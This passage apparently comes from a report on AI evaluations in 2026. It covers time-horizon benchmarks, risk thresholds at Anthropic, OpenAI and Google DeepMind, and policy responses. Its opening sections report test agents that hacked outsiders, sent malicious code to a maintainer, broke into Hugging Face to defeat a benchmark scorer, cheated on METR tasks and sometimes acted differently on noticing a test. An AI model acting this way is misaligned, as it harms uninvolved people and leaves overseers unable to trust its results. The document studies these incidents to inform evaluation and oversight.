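AISI partly blames its own set-up. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters to see what the models could do, and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Mistakes in some instructions also led agents to believe their task had no legitimate solution. But some agents attacked outsiders even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

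AISI disclosed this on 4 August. A second testing organisation disclosed similar cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Whether long-task scores gave warning

Scores on long tasks had already indicated what the agents could do. By May, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon had reached the top of METR's task suite, and agents had improved fastest at work that can be checked, such as finding weaknesses in software. RepliBench had also shown agents getting better at obtaining computing power. In July the agents did so outside a test, by taking over a machine that someone else was renting.

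The scores did not measure whether agents would use these abilities against outsiders, or what many agents could do together. Wijk and colleagues thought the group had reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some of the group's experiments needed one agent to submit its work while others remained to learn from the result.

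Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get.

The most useful warnings came from behaviour that interfered with measuring ability. In June, METR could not settle on one time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, and the May report had already described agents breaking rules on hard tasks. Neither finding predicted an attack by hundreds of agents, but both showed the main element of that attack, which was agents breaking the rules rather than failing. Evaluators who want early warning should therefore publish how often and how agents cheat, along with their scores.

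The incidents also weaken the institute's doubts from 2025 about whether agents could succeed against real organisations, since a group of agents has now broken into one. It remains less certain that agents could complete the later stages of self-replication, because these agents were looking for information about a test and Hugging Face locked them out.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes reassuring results less reliable, because a model that behaves well when it notices a test might behave differently elsewhere. It can also lead a model to deliberately underperform on capability tests.

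The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for deliberate underperformance. An automatic monitor found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to do badly, but in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. With a perfect monitor, finding nothing in 2,700 transcripts would suggest a rate below about one run in 900, but this monitor is imperfect and can only find intentions that a model writes down.

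Models can underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automatic monitors. The institute's detection methods include reading a model's output and examining its internal activity. Both became less accurate when the institute tried them on a larger model doing a complex task, possibly because honest mistakes are more common on hard tasks and look much like deliberate ones.

Evaluation awareness also makes alarming results harder to interpret. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the exercise was fictional. An agent that thought the maintainer was fictional has shown less willingness to harm people than one that knew he was real. The maintainer would have received the same malicious code either way, so a model that mistakes real people for part of a test is dangerous even if it means no harm.

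In the Hugging Face case, the agents knew they were being tested, and this helped cause the attack. They had read the benchmark's paper, formed a theory of how the scorer worked and set out to defeat it. Researchers could remove that incentive by using only solvable tasks and telling agents exactly how they will be scored. But they would then learn less about how agents behave when a task is impossible, which also happens in ordinary work.

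Both incidents happened in hacking tests with some safety filters switched off, so they don't show how often agents would do this in normal use. To find out, evaluators would have to search records of ordinary work for the same behaviour. AISI has started by checking its own past tests for similar actions that nobody noticed at the time.

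## Whether longer tasks show general autonomy

A rising time horizon could mean that agents are becoming able to act independently in the world, or only that they are getting better at well-defined software tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used hacking skills that their benchmark scores had suggested. Two months later, Google's own data showed its agents reaching 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes.

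METR claims less for its measure than many readers of its chart do. In a METR (2026) post on the measure's limits, one of the 2025 paper's main authors said he did not know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### Tidy tasks

Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too contrived to show whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous. Much of his case comes from METR's own paper, which lists five differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task. The agent never has to work with or against anyone. Few tasks require it to ration a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually changes only when the agent acts.

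No model in the 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. The 30% figure is out of date. Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview had a four-hour horizon at 80% success. Most tasks in the suite take less than eight hours, so an agent that reliable is very unlikely to fail 70% of the messier half.

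His objection is stronger for the work that METR left out. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR's tasks averaged 3.2 on its messiness scale of 0 to 16 and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Todd concludes from the similar trends on messier and cleaner tasks that agents are still on track to do messy work, but will take longer to get there. The data support this only for tasks that score up to 8. METR's November tests of judgement suggest that agents are also improving at messier work, but they don't give a growth rate to compare with the time horizon's.

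None of METR's tasks involves interacting with a person, so it is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. A METR researcher asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do it alone. Only an agent that could work alone would be autonomous in the sense that matters for loss of control.

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 task families in the suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, and most tasks of about that length were hacking contests and machine-learning exercises that companies can train for. METR's researcher accepts part of this argument. Developers can train models on any task that a program can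 score, so to avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones companies train on, which is hard.

Training for the test could therefore make time horizons rise faster than general ability. The scores still have some meaning, though, because the agents' hacking skills also worked against Hugging Face's real servers.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

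In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but call the vertical axis of the chart arbitrary. How long a person takes to count the words in a passage depends mostly on the passage's length. They think one could probably put together two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would solve half of each. Its four-minute horizon would then reflect METR's choice of tasks. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for years.

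METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this objection by checking whether AI systems do worse on tasks that take people longer. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they clearly do. On questions about videos, the link was weak. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly when the video was under two minutes long and 67.4% when it lasted 30 to 60 minutes. On freelance coding jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

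Marcus and Davis are right that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for some kinds of work, but it is a reasonable measure for much software work. METR suggests that length makes a task harder when a longer task has more steps that must all succeed. A question about a long film may need no more steps than a question about a short one. Escaping human control would take an AI many steps, so the objection is weaker there.

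Their argument about the choice of tasks still applies to the level of the horizon, because a suite with a different mix of work can give a very different number.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's researchers applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and made a separate estimate for Tesla's self-driving software. In mid-2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require using websites and desktop programs as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. A METR researcher also mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

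The delay from a low starting point depends on the growth rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. If the horizon doubles every four months, the delay is just under two years, which agrees with METR's estimate for computer use. At Tesla's rate, it would be more than nine years.

There is only limited evidence that time horizons grow as fast in fields where AI is weak as in fields where it is strong. METR had very few benchmarks with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields would catch up or stagnate. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. People also tend to build benchmarks for abilities they expect to improve soon, which could leave out fields where progress is slow. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks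 mostly don't test.

Second Thoughts compares this with manufacturing, where costs fall predictably as production grows, but more slowly for wind turbines than for transistors. Different AI abilities might likewise improve steadily at different rates. The slowest necessary skill would then determine when agents could automate AI research or survive outside a company, and it would be hard to predict that date from a software horizon.

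### Whether half is enough

The importance of Marcus's complaint about the 50% success rate depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, and the researcher does it by hand whenever the agent fails. If checking takes 20 minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time cuts the average from four hours to 2 hours 20 minutes. If checking takes two and a half hours, the agent raises the average to four and a half hours.

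METR's researcher similarly thinks some hard-to-check tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before people should hand them to an agent. He also doubts that doubling the time horizon doubles the amount of automation, because a better agent needs help less often but probably fails in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

This helps explain why long horizons coexist with little automation. When the best horizons were about an hour, Epoch AI pointed out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write them. The same point also explains why agents can be very useful without being independent. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, but those researchers can check what the model does.

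### Nine minutes at work

Naam has the most direct evidence against treating the time horizon as a measure of general autonomy, because his figures come from real work at AI companies. At 80% success, he gives horizons of nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Those ratios imply benchmark horizons of about six hours for Google's agents and nine for OpenAI's. Naam extrapolated these horizons, which METR did not measure, from Epoch's capability index, using the rule of thumb that a five-point gain goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Nine hours is only a little more than one doubling above Mythos Preview's four, so an error in the extrapolation is unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap.

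Naam adjusts OpenAI's workplace figure upward, which makes the comparison fairer because METR tries to keep ambiguous requests and faulty tools out of its tasks.

However, he could not correct for how well the person behind each time estimate knows the code. METR's contractors are new to it, whereas OpenAI describes its task lengths only as "the estimated time a human would take", without specifying that person's experience. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume an experienced employee, the 5-to-18-fold difference that METR found between contractors and maintainers would reduce the gap to between 2 and 8 times. If they assume a newcomer, the whole gap remains.

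The companies' agents also face a stricter rule than METR's in one respect. METR's agents get complete instructions at the start, whereas OpenAI's November figures leave out successes in which a person stepped in. Those made up more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September count, so including them would have more than doubled the success rate. A measure of independence should count it as a failure when a person rescues a failing agent. But a researcher might also step in after changing their mind about what they want, which has nothing to do with the agent's ability.

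### Whether the gap is growing

If the gap stayed at 33 times, agents at work would be about five doublings behind the benchmarks, or 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November. Naam accepts that exponential growth would quickly close even a 100-fold gap, so his claim that the gap is widening matters more than its size.

OpenAI's success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks allow a rough check. The calculation that gave its workplace horizons for October also works for March:

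| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Over the same seven months, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown by a factor of 3.8. Naam's rule of thumb gives a factor of 3.1 to 3.8, depending on whether one uses Epoch's growth rate for the whole field or OpenAI's rate for its own models. On these figures, the gap grew by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 at 50% success and 2.4 to 3 at 80%.

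The 80% horizon is much less reliable. Agents succeeded at less than half of the tasks in both bands, so the curve has to extend far beyond the data to reach 80%, and small changes in the data move the estimate a lot. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16. Doing worse on long tasks would have made agents look more reliable on short ones. METR's researcher warns that progress on the hardest tasks can also lower the 80% horizon in METR's own curves, because they have only two adjustable numbers. At OpenAI, the odds of success rose most on the longer tasks, which would produce this effect.

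Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI is also 16 minutes, although the calculation above makes no adjustment. The agreement is partly luck.

The success rates can be compared without extrapolation. Between March and October, the odds that an agent would succeed rose by a factor of 2.8 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. On METR's curves, a horizon that grew by a factor of 3.8 would multiply the odds at a fixed task length by about 2.2 with Opus 4.5's slope and 3.8 with Mythos Preview's. Agents at OpenAI therefore seem to have improved on tasks of two to eight hours about as fast as the benchmark trend would predict.

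Naam's comparison covers June to October. The benchmark trend predicts only about one doubling in those four months, which a change in what researchers delegate could easily hide. His claim that the gap is growing rapidly may be right for highly reliable work, but it needs data from a longer period.

The difference greatly affects forecasts. The 80% horizon at OpenAI would have to double about five times to reach the nine hours already estimated from benchmarks. That would take about two years at the pace of the 50% horizon in the table, but about eight years at the pace of the 80% horizon.

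### What would settle the disagreement

OpenAI could compare the scales directly by running its classifier on METR's tasks, whose human times are known. If the classifier's estimates were about a tenth of METR's times, the difference between a newcomer and an expert would explain most of the gap. If the estimates matched METR's times, Naam's gap would be real. METR's contractors could also time themselves on a sample of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate.

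Computer use will test whether agents catch up in fields where they are weak. If METR's two-year estimate is right, agents should have horizons of roughly 100 minutes on computer-use tasks by the spring of 2027. Reaching that level by then would support the view that weak performance in a field only delays the trend, while a horizon of still only a few minutes would support the sceptics, especially if software horizons had kept doubling.

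In May 2026, Marcus predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI system can do. A much higher score would count against his view, because it would suggest that ability on software tasks carries over to other paid work. A low score would fit his view, though it would not show how fast later models are improving.

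The most informative test would use tasks that score above 8 on METR's messiness scale, involve real people, and allow mistakes that the agent can't undo. If time horizons doubled as fast on those tasks as on tidy ones, that would answer much of Witkin's objection. If agents still failed to organise a simple party but could complete month-long programming projects, he would have a strong case that the chart measures little besides programming.

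## The risk conclusions that developers and evaluators have published

AI developers have to judge their models before the dispute over what time horizons measure is settled. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Each has thresholds for AI that does AI research. In August 2025 developers and evaluators could still argue that the models were too weak to come near these thresholds. By November 2026 Anthropic had declared one of its thresholds met.

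### What the thresholds require

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. For this second route, automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

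OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it has cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

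Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. One of its thresholds is for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Another is for AI that can fully automate, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI.

Two companies with the same evidence could therefore reach different conclusions. A company whose pace of progress had doubled because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold, but would have to become another 2.5 times faster to meet the pace test in OpenAI's Critical level. Google doesn't define "substantially" with a number, which leaves more to its own judgement. The workplace chart in its card for Gemini 4 Argon shows no trend, so it can't establish whether Google's threshold has been met.

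OpenAI's High level concerns how much a model helps individuals, so a company can test for it by asking them. In an internal poll that comes close to this test, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. The poll has the usual weaknesses of a staff survey.

### Judging from what models cannot do

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged the model to be below High for self-improvement, citing tests that included MLE-bench and PaperBench. METR assessed GPT-5 before its release and thought it unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, partly because of its time horizon. The time horizon is reassuring only if the model was trying on the tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose,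 and it also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered a checklist of questions about whether anything else could have made the results misleading.

In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR projected OpenAI's time horizons six months ahead and judged rogue replication very unlikely over that period. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also announced that METR would assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into a public judgement on the industry.

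The reason for this change became clearer in 2026. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating left METR with three different time-horizon estimates. An argument that a model cannot do something needs an upper limit on its ability, and METR no longer had one it trusted. Its May report on four companies had already based its reassurance instead on the companies' ability to find and shut down a large rogue deployment.

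### The February survey

Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. By then Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied on an internal survey of how staff used the model, along with other evidence that it did not publish.

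In May, METR found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, too few answer options, and problems with how its questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which would move the result by five percentage points in a survey of 20 people.

METR's more important objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had considered what would happen if a model automated research completely, but AI could speed research up a great deal before then. A company whose staff still choose every experiment might move twice as fast, which would give its safety work half as long to keep up. Evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher does not rule out such a speedup.

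METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports. Outsiders had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months, and some would probably have noticed if it could run a research programme in a field such as biology, but a company that had automated part of its AI research might have kept quiet about it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

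### Just under a doubling

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, covering February to July. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low.

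The main question had become how fast Anthropic was moving. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not believe the research was yet twice as fast. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

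METR's staff read the private version. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers closest to the question, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

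METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data. At that pace, a company makes 1.97 years of normal progress in a year, 11 days short of the two-year threshold in Anthropic's policy. Nobody can measure acceleration that precisely. METR's range for October ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so whether the company had reached the threshold depended on judgement.

METR can consistently think that the threshold had been crossed and that the risk was low. The risk estimate was about whether the July models would contribute to a catastrophe, whereas Anthropic intends the threshold to trigger preparations before the danger arrives. A company that waited for a high risk estimate would have lost the time the threshold was meant to provide.

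METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR's study of acceleration drew on far more evidence but was published with heavy redactions, so the public has so far been less able to check it.

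Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. The blogger Zvi criticised the Trust in *Anthropic Risk Report* for not doing so in August.

### The threshold met

Anthropic's estimates of its pace kept rising in the system cards it published that autumn, and METR's November estimate was higher still. Ajeya Cotra compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy and wrote, in a post that Zvi quoted, that the threshold "has already been crossed".

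Her reading depends on what "twice as fast" is measured against. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, and also with the pace it would expect now without such help. On METR's central guesses, the current pace is about 1.7 times what Anthropic could do today without AI, so against that baseline it has not doubled.

Cotra's reading fits the policy better, though. Anthropic requires only that automation account for a substantial part of the doubling. That condition would be pointless if the baseline already included every other cause of faster progress, because AI would then account for all of the doubling.

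Anthropic settled the matter in an unusual place. The company was preparing to sell shares, and Zinner compared three versions of its filing with the American securities regulator:

- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November.** It added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
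- **10 November.** It had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This judgement covers a single model, so it can be true alongside the statement about where the company is heading. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo report, also interprets the change as a reassessment of future systems, not a sign of a new discovery.

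Few people outside Anthropic can test the determination. It rests on forecasts, and METR said that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing forecasts for future models, among other material. In the filing, Anthropic did not name the models it had in mind or say how large an acceleration it expected, or when. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish had promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, ETV Bharat reported. Investors received the determination five days later, with further reports still to come.

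### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic's policy includes plans for this point. The company wants to record all critical AI development work and use AI systems to search the records for insider threats, both human and AI. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of alignment. According to 80,000 Hours, the security must be strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers.

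Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and he calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry that Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. Zvi thinks a company in the lead should meet the standard it considers necessary for everyone.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would start the main training of its next model at least six weeks late, in January, and use the time to improve security and alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research would be exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account of the announcement, objects that outsiders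 cannot verify the delay, because they did not see the original schedule and will not see when training begins. Anthropic also decides which research is exempt.

The two-week waiting period is short given the pace of progress that prompted it. At 29 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, the company gains about one point in that time. Even if all progress stopped for those two weeks, the effect would be smaller than the uncertainty in most of the estimates above. The wait may have a different purpose, since two weeks is enough time to look for signs of sabotage or deception in a model before it begins to shape its successor, provided that Anthropic's staff know what to look for.

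### How the reasoning changed

The table puts the main findings in order of date.

| Subject | Date | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenAI: below High for self-improvement. METR: catastrophic risk unlikely | Engineering tests, time horizon, review of the model's reasoning |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: rogue replication very unlikely for six months | Projected time horizons, assurances from OpenAI |
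| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Anthropic: risk from automated research very low | Staff survey, unpublished evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | METR: very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate | METR's tests, no public reports of automated research |
| Agents inside four companies | May 2026 | METR: small rogue deployment plausible, large one unlikely to last | Tests, incidents, companies' ability to respond |
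| Anthropic's models of 15 July | August 2026 | Anthropic: risk low, pace less than doubled | Leading indicators of acceleration |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Anthropic: at least 1.5 times the old pace | Benchmark trend |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | Anthropic: about 1.7 times the old pace | Benchmark trend |
| Anthropic's models of 15 July | 5 November 2026 | METR: risk low, threshold plausibly crossed | Private risk report, internal data |
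| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic: threshold not met, but uncertain | Model not close to replacing research staff |
| Anthropic as a whole | 10 November 2026 | Anthropic: threshold met | Overall pace, expected future models |

As the risk conclusions became more worrying, the evidence for them became harder to check. In 2025 the conclusions rested mostly on tests that an outsider could repeat, at least in principle. Anyone with access to GPT-5 could run similar tasks and see whether it failed. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's staff survey in this way, and the forecasts behind the November determination are even less public.

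For loss of control, METR's May report moves from an inability argument to a control argument, as Clymer and colleagues had expected. But a control argument does little about acceleration, because an agent that speeds up research is doing what the company wants, so monitors would have no reason to block it. Once a developer can no longer claim that its models contribute little to AI research, it has to argue that the pace is still manageable or that its safeguards are improving as quickly as its models. Anthropic made the first argument in August. Its plans for security and alignment work are a step towards the second, but neither Anthropic nor METR has yet measured progress on safeguards in a comparable way.

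### Whether the warning came in time

Cotra's forecasts show how a well-informed person read the indicators. On 14 January 2026 the best measured time horizon was about five hours. If horizons had kept doubling slightly less than twice a year, the record at the end of 2026 would have been just under 20 hours. She explains on Planned Obsolescence that she allowed for some acceleration and chose a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

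Claude Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Going from five hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and this one model accounted for 1.3 of them. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally because its confidence interval was wide. She was more impressed by the model's results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 tasks that would take experts more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. On 5 March she wrote that agents would probably have a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if a horizon that long could be measured.

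Later results support the direction of her correction. By September, GPT-6 Astra was reported to manage tasks of about 40 hours, which was already her 80th percentile for December. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of the year. Her second forecast may therefore prove slightly high, but her January median was too low by a factor of three or more.

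She also doubted that horizons would mean much at that length. Debugging one failing test is almost impossible to split among several people, but teams routinely divide up a month-long project. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might be able to manage projects of any size by breaking them up for other agents to complete. Cotra thought this would probably not work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Still, if an evaluator set a danger line at a horizon of one year, agents could in effect reach it when their measured horizon was only a few weeks. A colleague proposed instead measuring tasks by how long a large human team would take.

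METR's time-horizon chart gave some warning in February, nine months before Anthropic declared its threshold met. But the chart measured ability rather than acceleration, and the people who tried to forecast acceleration were mostly surprised. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic either. 80,000 Hours reports that Greenblatt later said he had been seriously wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered alarmist, had put a speed-up of this size in early 2027.

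A change of pace is slow to show up in benchmark trends. If Anthropic's models went from gaining 15 points a year to gaining 29, they would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. The gap would take about seven months to reach eight points, the size of the one-off jump that, on Toby Ord's reading, could explain much of the rise. By then, the models would have made about 14 months of progress at the old pace. Models also reflect research done before their release, which adds to the delay.

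Outside review adds further delay. METR published its judgement on the models of 15 July almost four months later, about the time it takes for the time horizon to double. Its review of Anthropic's February report came out in May, when Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the top of METR's task suite. Both reviews were useful for judging Anthropic's reasoning, but they came too late to prompt anyone to act before the company built its next model.

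Anthropic's policy allows for this problem by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This can give an early warning, but only if the forecasts are good and the company is willing to act on them. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's determination came early or late without knowing what the company predicted. If Anthropic published a forecast of next year's index score, even as a range, people could compare it with the result and decide how much to trust the next one.

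### From findings to policy

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would be dangerous, but gave little evidence. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy research organisation, examined these claims for Congress and federal agencies.

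IFP's researchers found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research. Among other evidence, they cite a METR model projecting that over 99% of AI research tasks could be automated by 2032, and an experiment in which Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers, a very small baseline, on an open problem in AI safety. IFP also uses the seven-month doubling time for software horizons from METR's 2025 paper. Horizons have since been doubling about twice as fast, so a policymaker who relied on the older figure would expect to have much more time.

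They were less certain that automation would accelerate AI progress or cause serious harm. The evidence on acceleration conflicted. Anthropic's scores had begun rising faster with the Mythos models, but Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August. They thought the uncertainty justified preparation but not an immediate slowdown, partly because advanced AI could bring new medicines and faster growth. They warned that if no measures were ready when harm appeared, public pressure could lead to crude ones, such as a ban on new data centres.

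They propose that experts identify the automated research activities that could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from those activities to safety research or wider use of existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than today. A rule like this depends on noticing the crossing in time, which Anthropic admits it has sometimes failed to do, even with full access to its own data.

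IFP begins its 23 recommendations with calls for more information. It wants companies to publish data on the automation of their research, and Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks of that automation, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop expertise and guidelines. It also wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability.

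Amodei went further than IFP on one point in his announcement of 30 November, asking Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, according to Tech Trenches. Such a law would remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting alone, at least among American companies, but inspectors would have to know when a model finished training and what its copies were doing afterwards. IFP proposes a research programme on this kind of verification, including a test data centre designed so that outsiders can check how its chips are used.
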